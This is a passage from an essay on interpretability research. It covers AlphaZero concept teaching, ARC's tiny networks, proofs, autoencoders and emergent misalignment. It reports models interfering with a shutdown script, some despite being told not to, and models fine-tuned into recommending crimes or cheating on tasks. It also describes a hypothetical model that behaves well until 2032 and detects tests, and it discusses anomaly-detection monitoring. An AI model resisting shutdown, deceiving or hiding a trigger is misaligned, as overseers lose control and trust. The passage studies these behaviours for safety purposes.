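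They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. Another test eliminated the 27.1% of remaining concepts that AlphaZero's games did not represent consistently better than human games did, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

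Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

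| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the proportion of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, let a pawn chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the opponent's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster called the move "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis. His score on puzzles about this concept rose from none of four to two of four.

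*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the study, also describes a failure. For a concept that involved playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the training but rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards. The researchers suggest that people give a higher priority to keeping the king safe, and that this concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

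Schut and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. With only four players and a few puzzles each, differences in puzzle difficulty could explain some of the improvement. The players may also have learned simply to expect strange moves. The researchers compared networks trained on a concept with networks trained on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

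The study gives some support to the view that people can learn concepts a machine discovered on its own. It does not show how common alien concepts are, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach. It also does not show that the rejected concepts were alien, because many were probably already familiar or useful in only one position, and the teachability test used a neural network rather than a person as the learner.

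It is also unclear how well the grandmasters understood what they had learned. The researchers struggled to put the concepts into words and warn that their descriptions may be incomplete. A player can learn to find the right move without being able to say what the positions have in common. This kind of knowledge is often enough for chess players, but a developer who has to explain why a model is safe would need more.

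### Explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center avoids the problem of alien concepts because only an algorithm has to read its formal explanations, which may be as large as the network. The algorithm would use them to answer questions such as how often the network will cause a catastrophe.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would probably not count this kind of formal explanation as an explanation in the full sense. They hold that explanations are how people come to understand things, and that a compressed file, though shorter, does not usually make its contents easier to understand. A formal explanation has more uses than a compressed file, since an algorithm can use it to answer questions that would otherwise take an enormous number of samples. But the person who receives the answers may not understand how the network works any better than before.

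Mathematicians faced a similar question in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Today hardly anyone doubts the theorem, but many mathematicians still feel the proof does not explain why four colours are enough. They can trust the proof because they understand the general method and have checked the programs, even though nobody has worked through every case.

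The Center could hope for the same kind of trust. People could understand how the estimator works and study a proof that its estimates are accurate, even though they would not read the explanation of a particular network. If a developer wants an explanation only to rule out a certain kind of disaster, a reliable estimate might be enough.

Someone using a formal explanation still has to decide what to ask. The Center's plan depends on another program, a "catastrophe detector", to judge which outputs are catastrophic, and the Center admits that a cleverer model might fool it. A person reading an explanation might notice a danger that nobody had thought to define. The Center hopes to fill part of this gap with an algorithm that detects when a network's output looks safe for an unusual reason. But somebody would then want to know the reason, and might not be able to understand it from the formal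 explanation.

An unread explanation could therefore satisfy someone who wants an explanation for assurance, but not someone who wants one in order to understand. The Center's approach keeps the first half of step (4), that we can find the explanation, and gives up the second.

### Brute in themselves and brute for us

A behaviour has a smallest circuit even if nobody can find it, and a concept that no human can learn still affects the network's output. Such facts have explanations, but they are brute for us because we cannot find or follow those explanations.

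The facts that limit interpretability research are those that are brute for us, meaning that we cannot find or understand their explanations. Determinism guarantees that every output has some explanation, but researchers have good reason to worry that they will run out of time to find it, or will find it and not understand it.

Which facts are brute for us also depends on who we are and what we have seen. Only the person who chose the factors of the 600-digit number can say what they are. A record of training might reveal structure that nobody could find in the finished weights, and a few well-chosen examples can teach a grandmaster a plan he had always missed.

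A faster search or a better teacher would not help with residual randomness. As far as anyone can tell, nothing explains why the circuit outputs a 1 in exactly 502 of its 1,024 cases. A researcher who has failed to explain a behaviour often cannot tell whether it has no explanation or whether she needs a better algorithm, access to the training run, or a concept she has not yet learned.

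## How much of trained networks has been explained

Optimists about explaining neural networks cite the ones that researchers have completely reverse-engineered, but sceptics point out that these networks are small. The results are hard to compare because researchers use "explained" for very different achievements.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks intended as test cases for attempts to understand neural networks completely. Each network has between 8 and 1,408 parameters and performs a simple algorithmic task. The largest that the Center thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It put a lot of work into understanding one with 432 parameters but failed.

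In practice, the Center counts a network as explained when a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, deduced from the weights, does as well as sampling. It applies a stricter test, surprise accounting, for full understanding.

The Center has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and keep a few internal numbers as memory. At each step, the network combines its memory with the new number and replaces any negative results with zero. At the end, it scores each position and gives the one with the highest score as its answer.

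The smallest of these networks has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to pick the smaller one. The Center wrote a perfect version by hand. After its first step, the first neuron holds x₀ and the second holds −x₀, with any negative value replaced by zero, so the first minus the second is always x₀. After the second step, the neurons hold x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, again with any negative value replaced by zero. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second position is x₀ − x₁. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the 3.

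The trained network does almost the same thing with slightly imperfect weights. The difference between its scores is a multiple of x₀ minus a multiple of x₁, and the multiples depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions the multiples always give the right answer. In the other two they should be equal, but they match only to about one part in 2¹¹, so the network is wrong on about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹ of all inputs, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured error rate. The explanation therefore lets us estimate how often the network fails with a handful of operations instead of tens of thousands of samples.

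But this method checks the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time, the Center had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimate roughly matched sampling, but the Center is less sure that it fully understands this network.

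The 432-parameter network takes ten numbers as input, has 16 neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many regions to check, so the Center looked for neurons with recognisable functions and found five. One holds the largest number that came before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it. Two more track the largest number with one recent number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

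The Center used this idea to design a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time, but it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its design. Most of the remaining 11 neurons are densely connected to one another, and the descriptions of the first five are only approximate, with errors that nobody has dealt with. The Center therefore cannot efficiently deduce the trained network's 95.3% accuracy from its weights. Sampling is hard to beat here, since ten thousand random lists are enough to measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

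Two readers made further progress in the online comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a simple formula for four of the neurons, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. It accounted for about 99% of the variation in their activations, though closer to 95% in some cases. The other found that the network is always right if every number except the largest two is set to zero. In this simplified case, its memory moves along a spiral, and the angle indicates the position of the second-largest number. A smaller correction depends on which of the two came first.

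When somebody asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy, the second reader derived a separate formula for its final state for each of the 90 possible arrangements of the two numbers. These formulas leave out the other eight numbers, which must be involved in every mistake the network makes, since it makes none without them. The formulas therefore help explain why the network usually succeeds, but they cannot explain why it fails 4.7% of the time.

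As of October 2026, nobody seems to have solved the Center's challenge. The Center's results on random networks do not apply to trained ones, because its method relies on the networks being wide and untrained.

The Center points out that large language models can easily do these tasks, so anyone who wants to understand such a model fully will have to understand how it does them. One could object that this standard is too strict, because somebody who knows what five neurons do already understands something worth knowing. The Center would agree that such partial knowledge is worth having, but its standard is for full understanding.

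### Guarantees from understanding

A proof is a stricter test than an estimate because it has to hold in the worst case. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks had a single attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers tried to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy.

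One proof requires no understanding of the network, only running it on all 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million) and counting the right answers. A shorter proof has to skip some of these cases, which is safe only if we know something about how the network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, because a more faithful explanation gives a stronger guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

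Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Nearly all the attention therefore goes to the largest number, unless another is close to it in value. The head then copies what it attends to. They built 102 kinds of proof that relied on this account to different degrees.

| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Free parameters left unexplained |
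|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Analyses the network's parts separately, and checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also uses approximate regularities inside the attention head | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points, because the regularities the shorter proof uses are not exact. Without a trick that exploits how little one quantity varies, the guarantee would fall from 70% to 35%.

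The researchers could not compress one part of the network at all. The attention head copies 64 different numbers through a list of only 32, and they found no quicker way to check this than to multiply out the matrices. They think this was partly because they did not understand how the network does the copying.

Small errors were also a problem. The head's attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a much simpler matrix. In the real network, the small differences mostly don't build up. A proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless. Similarly, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but someone who knows nothing about the signs can only guarantee that the total is at most 100.

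Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, this limits what anyone could prove briefly about these networks, but not necessarily what we can estimate. They suggest settling for claims about the typical case, as the Alignment Research Center does.

The MLP layer in a network that does clock arithmetic is another component that looked impenetrable but turned out to have a short description. The 2023 analysis of clock arithmetic did not explain how this layer turned inputs into outputs. Later researchers studied a related network and described what the layer did by running it on every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the layer worked.

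Their network adds two numbers, a and b, on a clock with 59 hours. Each neuron in the MLP layer responds most strongly at a certain angle, φ, and the angle at which it affects the output is almost exactly 2φ. Yip and colleagues realised that the neurons resemble the thin rectangles that students draw under a curve to estimate its area. Together they approximate the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)),

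where φ runs from −π to π, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. The same pattern appeared in another 150 networks, and the researchers used it to bound the layer's error without running it on every pair of inputs.

Two papers from 2026 extend the available guarantees. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* describes how a program can either confirm that a circuit agrees with a short set of rules on every input in a stated domain or find a counterexample. It does not attempt to verify whole language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies to pretrained transformers, but its guarantees about their mechanisms cover only small changes to a particular input.

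### Large language models

Nobody can do anything similar for a whole large model. In *returning to arc*, Christiano gives the example of testing GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, on randomly generated maths problems. We can easily measure how often it solves them, but we cannot deduce that rate from how the model works. Researchers who study such models therefore use less demanding measures of success.

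Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To draw them, the researchers replaced the model's MLP layers with a substitute that used more interpretable features, then added corrections to keep the output on that prompt the same. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to "Austin". The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

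That figure is the researchers' judgement, and it doesn't mean they understood a quarter of the model. Each graph covers one prompt, and the corrections it contains are unexplained. Most of the published examples were successes.

Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into interpretable features, offer a more objective measure. We can add the features back together and see how much of the original activations they capture. In 2024, Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

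Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied this remainder in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error, and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Noise should not be predictable by such a simple rule, so at least that half has a regularity that the autoencoders missed, though that regularity may not correspond to any concept a person would recognise. The other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features. It could be noise, or structure that autoencoders are badly suited to finding.

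Researchers can also train networks to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of a network's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits they found for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability. But sparse networks take far more compute to train and run, and the researchers could not yet scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. Finding a simple circuit for a task in a sparse network also doesn't show that an ordinary network uses a simple circuit for that task.

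Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cover both approaches in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They warn of a gap between what models can do and people's understanding of how they do it, and think it may widen as models grow.

When researchers report finding "the circuit" for a behaviour, its size depends partly on the threshold they set for a circuit to pass. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 recurrent networks that all reached 100% accuracy. At one threshold, the smallest circuit that passed had two components in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In a language model, the size changed from two components to three and back to two during the second half of training.

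### "Much is unexplained, so some of it is brute"

What remains unexplained at any given time is a mixture of what has no structure and what our methods have missed. Determinism rules out behaviours that have no explanation at all. The claim that some behaviours have no short explanation is more plausible, but the results so far don't support it either. The MLP layer in the clock network had no known short description until Yip and colleagues found one, and half of the autoencoders' error turned out to be predictable.

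Each failed search for structure in a network makes structure less likely, but how much less likely depends on how good the search was. Suppose we think there is an even chance that a network has a short explanation. If our method finds 90% of such explanations, a failure reduces the chance to about 9%. If it finds only 10% of them, a failure reduces the chance to about 47%.

For most networks, nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. The Center thinks researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding very complex ones. A few people have tried and failed to explain the 432-parameter network over a fairly short time, which is too little evidence for strong conclusions about what it contains.

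### "Past mysteries were solved, so all will be"

Past successes show that some networks have compact explanations, but optimists are wrong to treat them as a fair sample. Researchers chose clock arithmetic and finding the largest number partly because they expected tidy algorithms. Gross and colleagues used lists of four numbers because those were the longest for which they could feasibly check every input. A network that nobody could make sense of is also less likely to become a paper. We therefore can't tell from these successes what proportion of networks have compact explanations.

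Christiano makes a better version of the argument, drawing on mathematics and physics. He imagines simulating billiard balls and finding that they gather on one side of the table, or testing a search algorithm that works 99% of the time instead of the expected 1%. He says people have eventually understood essentially every such result well enough for their calculations to agree with it. He sees neural networks as the same kind of computation, only far more complex.

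This is more convincing than a list of interpretability successes, because people usually notice such phenomena for being surprising, not for being easy to explain. But selection may still play a part, since the surprises mathematicians can notice by hand may tend to have explanations they can find by hand, while training algorithms aren't limited to what can be noticed by hand.

Christiano recognises this problem, and separates the claim that good explanations exist from the claim that we can find them. He thinks the first is very likely true. The second depends on whether explaining a phenomenon is much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have done both by hand, and he hopes that if an algorithm can find a complicated behaviour, an algorithm can also find its explanation, though he gives this less than an even chance.

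### What would settle a particular case

Better evidence would come from testing methods on networks whose structure we already know. Researchers could take the Center's handmade network for finding the second-largest number, disguise it by mixing up its neurons, and see whether a method recovers the design. If the method fails this test, we learn little when it finds nothing in a trained network. If it passes on many different designs, its failures on trained networks begin to count as evidence that they contain no similar structure.

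We can also examine what an explanation leaves out. If a simple rule predicts the remainder, as with the autoencoders, the method has missed something. We could also test whether the details of the unexplained weights matter by replacing those weights with random ones that have the same overall statistics and checking whether the network's behaviour stays the same. For the 432-parameter network, the behaviour seems more likely to collapse, because removing almost any neuron badly damages its accuracy.

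However, a collapse would not prove that the weights contain a pattern, since replacing weights that store a list of random facts would also destroy the network's answers. We have to look at the task to distinguish these cases. Random labels have no short description, but a few lines of code can find the second-largest number. The network's correct answers therefore have a short description even if its method of computing them is messy, but its mistakes may not have one.

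Researchers occasionally find a positive reason to stop looking for a rule. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* describes a small transformer that labels each pair in a 113 by 113 grid as 0 or 1, and the labels form shapes when plotted. The solvers concluded that the network had memorized the shapes rather than learned an equation. They based this on an analysis of how the network produces the labels, which is much better evidence than a failure to guess the equation. However, their analysis was incomplete. They simplified the network by fixing its attention pattern, which reduced its accuracy from 98.6% to 92.7%, and they expected the part they removed to be noise but did not confirm it.

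The Center is optimistic, but one of its researchers writes in an overview that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying structure, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Christiano thinks that if the Center's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

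## Which unexplained behaviours are worth pursuing

Anyone who uses a language model for an afternoon can find more unexplained behaviours than a research team could investigate in a year, so researchers have to choose which ones to pursue. Under step (5) of the argument, we ought to seek the explanations we lack, and the regulative reading of the principle of sufficient reason would apply that rule equally to every behaviour. Knowing that a behaviour has an explanation doesn't help researchers choose, because every behaviour has one in the weak sense that determinism guarantees.

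### What a why-question asks

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and holds that the words of the question rarely settle what the person is asking. A why-question has three parts:

- the **topic**, which is the fact to be explained;
- the **contrast class**, which is a set of alternatives that includes the topic;
- the **relevance relation**, which determines what sort of reason would count as an answer.

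The answer to why Adam ate the apple depends on the contrast the asker has in mind. Eve's offer of an apple explains why he ate an apple rather than a pear, but we need to know his motives to explain why he ate the fruit rather than refusing it. The relevance relation, which determines what kind of factor counts as an answer, can vary too. An engineer who asks why a conductor in a power station is warped may want to know what happened just before it warped, or which standing conditions, such as a magnetic field, made the warping possible.

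The glitch-token explanation shows why GPT-3 answered "distribute" rather than repeating " SolidGoldMagikarp", but not why it answered "distribute" rather than "umbrella".

Van Fraassen also explains when we can properly reject a why-question instead of answering it. A why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that at least one reason of the relevant sort is true. It arises only if what we already accept implies the first two and does not rule out the third. Asking why Peter rather than Paul has a disease makes no sense if they both have it. Similarly, a developer who asks why her model refused a request that a rival accepted should first check whether the rival refuses it just as often.

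Whether a question arises depends on what the person asking it believes. A physicist who accepts standard quantum mechanics can reject the question of why a radium atom decayed this morning rather than tomorrow, because the theory rules out any such reason, but a physicist who accepts Bohm's deterministic theory cannot reject it.

Hardly any questions about neural networks can be rejected in this way. Nobody has ruled out a pattern behind the 502 cases in which the 49% circuit outputs 1, so the question of why there are 502 rather than 512 still arises. But a question that arises may not be worth pursuing.

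Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's account is too permissive because it places no limit on the relevance relation. On his account, the positions of the planets could explain a death if somebody asked for that sort of reason. Van Fraassen does allow us to judge answers afterwards against scientific knowledge, and astrology would do badly. His theory can also describe a researcher who accepts only mechanistic answers, but it gives her no reason to prefer them apart from what she wants to do with them.

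### Do some facts call for explanation?

People often defend an investigation by claiming that a fact "calls for explanation". Baras (2022), in *Calling for Explanation*, distinguishes five things they might mean:

1. The fact makes people curious.
2. It is fitting to be curious about it.
3. We currently have no explanation of it.
4. We have reason to look for one.
5. We have reason to believe that it has a special kind of explanation, so that it is not a coincidence.

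Step (5) is a claim of the fourth sort, and Gowers's no-coincidence principle is close to the fifth. These two sorts of claim are easy to confuse. Baras describes a long dispute between the philosophers Huw Price and Craig Callender over whether the low entropy (roughly, the lack of disorder) of the early universe calls for explanation. Price said it does and Callender said it doesn't, but they could both be right. Price meant that physicists should try to explain it, while Callender meant that leaving it unexplained is not a serious mark against a theory.

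Baras also points out that someone can accept the principle of sufficient reason and still think that only some facts call for explanation. Suppose repeated coin tosses give an irregular sequence of heads and tails. The speed and position of each toss explain its result, and together these explanations account for the whole sequence. Baras calls this a "highly conjunctive explanation". It satisfies the principle, but the sequence is still a coincidence. An execution trace explains a network's output in much the same way.

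Baras concludes that we should give up the idea that some facts are special in the fifth sense. He finds no single property that all striking facts share and no single kind of explanation that they all require. He also finds no good support for treating strikingness as a separate reason for belief, alongside the ordinary rules for weighing evidence.

On the rival view, a fact matters only when it shifts our belief between hypotheses, which it does when it is more probable under one than another. Baras imagines rolling a die 20 times and getting 42321261124654416224. A fair die had about a 1 in 3.7 × 10¹⁵ chance of producing this sequence, but so did every other sequence, so we learn nothing. If he had written the number in his notebook beforehand, the sequence itself would be no more striking, but we should suspect a trick, because a trick would make that sequence likely.

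Researchers can use this view to compare unexplained behaviours. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.1% chance that her model is only pretending to share her aims. She notices that it repeats one rare string incorrectly, which is equally likely whether or not the model is pretending, so the chance stays at 0.1%. She also notices that it behaves better when the prompt mentions a test. If this is fifty times as likely in a model that is pretending as in one that isn't, the chance rises to almost 5%.

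The method works only for hypotheses that somebody has thought of. A developer can use it to decide what to believe, but the choice of what to do also depends on what an investigation would require and what it might prevent.

### An invented example with costs

Suppose two behaviours are equally unexplained, and investigating either one takes 10 units of resources. The investigation prevents a loss of 1,000 units half the time if the cause is dangerous, but achieves nothing if the cause is harmless. The expected return is therefore 500 units multiplied by the chance that the cause is dangerous.

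| Chance that the cause is dangerous | Expected return | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 10 | −9.5 |
| 5% | 25 | 10 | +15 |

The investigation is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 2%. This calculation doesn't depend on how mysterious the behaviour is.

The size of the possible loss and the chance that an investigation prevents it matter as much as the chance of danger. If the possible loss were 100,000 units, even the oddity with a 0.1% chance of danger would be worth investigating, because the expected return would be 50. If an investigation prevented the loss only one time in ten, the return on the oddity with a 5% chance would fall to 5, and it would not be worth investigating. Residual randomness and the difficulty of finding circuits both make an investigation less likely to succeed.

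In practice nobody knows these numbers accurately, and the calculation leaves out scientific curiosity, which is a good reason to study something. But curiosity only makes it permissible for a researcher to investigate, whereas under step (5) she ought to.

### Emergent misalignment

One of the best examples of an oddity that was worth pursuing is a 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and receives code with a security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

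Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In a control experiment, they used the same flawed code but had the user request it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it.

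This control made the puzzle unusually precise. Researchers had to explain why the model became broadly harmful rather than just bad at secure programming, and why the apparent purpose of the code mattered. As Nadaf points out, nobody would need an explanation if narrow training had produced a narrow change. The stakes were also high, because companies fine-tune models all the time and would not expect a batch of bad code to affect how a model answers questions about money or health.

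In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that the effect extends beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and each produced broad misalignment. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared in a reasoning model trained with rewards for bad answers rather than examples of them. Because a reward carries far less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suggested that training was drawing on something already in the model.

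To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder that split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, and then proceeded in four steps.

1. They ran the model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and selected about 1,000 features from those whose activity had increased most.
2. They added each of these features to the activations of the original model to see which made its answers misaligned.
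3. They subtracted the most effective features from the activations of the misaligned models to see whether the answers improved.
4. They looked at the texts that activated the remaining features most strongly.

Wang and colleagues ended up with ten features. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

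Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, because imitating them makes the training examples more probable. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model starts to behave badly in those ways too.

With this explanation, a developer could have monitored the toxic persona feature and had a warning that ordinary testing did not give. The feature was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models still scored 0% on the test for misalignment. Models fine-tuned on health advice began to fail that test when 25% of the data was bad, and those fine-tuned on code when 75% was. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming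 tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive on others.

Wang and colleagues also repaired a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well. The result is useful, but it depended less on the explanation, since someone who knew nothing about personas could have tried the same fine-tuning.

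Later work gives the explanation some support. Nadaf gave a language model identical words from a speaker described as either reckless or careful, and compared the model's activations. The differences defined a small set of directions in the activations, which existed before any harmful fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

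However, removing the directions this way also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented the model from imitating any bad character. Removing them only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf studied a single model, with 14 billion parameters. In that model, insecure code did not produce more misaligned answers than the same code framed as teaching material, whereas it did in the experiments by Betley and colleagues.

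Other researchers are testing how far the account extends. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the method of adding and subtracting features on three open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the misalignment varies across questions, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning can partly predict how it will answer afterwards.

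Nobody has traced the circuits that connect these features to particular answers, and Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of this connection. Nobody has explained why the model suggested robbing a bank before it suggested a Ponzi scheme, either. The explanation was still useful because it answered the question people had a reason to ask.

### The case for explaining everything

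Emergent misalignment was a fairly easy case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody had already noticed the behaviour, another model could reliably detect it, and researchers could compare the network before and after a short period of training. A dangerous behaviour that nobody has noticed offers none of these advantages.

The best argument for explaining every oddity is that we often cannot tell in advance which ones matter. In the invented example, suppose a model has a thousand oddities, each with a 0.1% chance of a dangerous cause. Investigating them one at a time would cost 10,000 units and return only 500. But if the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one oddity has a dangerous cause. A method that could examine all thousand together, with the same rate of success, would be worth having if it cost less than 500 units.

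The Alignment Research Center hopes to develop such a method. One intended use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means explaining why a model produces its usual outputs and then flagging any output that the explanation does not cover. This would not require knowing beforehand what the danger looked like.

This method needs a nearly complete account of the model's normal reasoning. Suppose an explanation covers 99.9% of a model's normal outputs, and one output in a million is dangerous. A million outputs will then produce about a thousand false alarms and at most one real one. If researchers reduce the false alarms by ignoring everything their explanation misses, they may ignore the dangerous output too. A developer who wants to detect abnormal reasoning therefore has reason to explain many behaviours that do not matter in themselves.

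A second use is estimating how often a model will fail when failures are too rare to show up in testing. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton imagines a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. It behaves exactly as its developers want if the year appears to be earlier than 2032, and completely differently otherwise. Developers could try to trigger the bad behaviour with fake newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies and infer that it was being tested.

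Someone who could see the model's structure might not need a convincing fake article. Suppose that one neuron checks the president's name, two others check other details, and the model behaves badly only if all three activate. The developers do not know which details would activate them, so they generate articles with random ones. Hardly any of these articles will activate all three neurons at once. But an algorithm could estimate how often each neuron activates, work out that all three could activate together, and give the developers something to train against.

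Very small probabilities matter because a failure that occurs once in ten billion inputs today could become routine in 2032 if circumstances change. ARC (the Alignment Research Center) would like to use estimates of these probabilities during training. One process would search for kinds of input that make a catastrophe more likely, while another would adjust the model to make it less likely. Sampling would be far too slow for this if catastrophes were rare.

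The early results are modest. Hilton's team tested transformers with one to four layers, and counted it as a catastrophe when the model's top choice for the next token was a particular word, such as "tree". They chose words that came up less than once in 100,000 inputs, and gave each method about as much computing time as 100,000 runs of the model.

The team's best method for using the model's internals split the final activations from each sample into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, so a thousand samples would give a million combinations. This method did better than simple sampling, but worse than methods that searched for inputs on which the word was more likely, without examining the model's structure. Those search methods would probably fail on the model that waits for 2032, since no search is guaranteed to find a convincing input. But nobody has yet shown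 that an explanation of a trained language model would do better.

A general method would also need a rule for what to leave out, which is the problem Matolcsi raised about "Barack" and "Obama".

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Many researchers doubt that full explanations will arrive in time to be useful. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Under its new "pragmatic" programme, a project starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI. Researchers then choose a task on which they can measure progress and try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought. They use complicated tools for examining a network's internals only if these are not enough.

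Two members of the team had already used this approach to investigate an alarming behaviour that looked like an instinct for self-preservation. In a test designed by Palisade Research, a non-profit, some models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought and found that the model seemed to treat the shutdown as an obstacle to completing its task. When they changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped interfering.

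This took far less work than finding a circuit, and it changed what the behaviour appeared to mean. But it was not the whole explanation. Palisade later reported that several models sometimes interfered even when explicitly instructed not to, so researchers who stop at the first satisfactory answer may miss part of the explanation.

In a May 2025 article, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had produced little of practical value, and that the field's basic assumption was mistaken. In their view, complex systems such as the weather and the brain do not reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and we should not expect a huge neural network to do so either. They recommended studying patterns of activity spread across many neurons, and using these patterns to monitor and control models, without first working out what the individual parts do.

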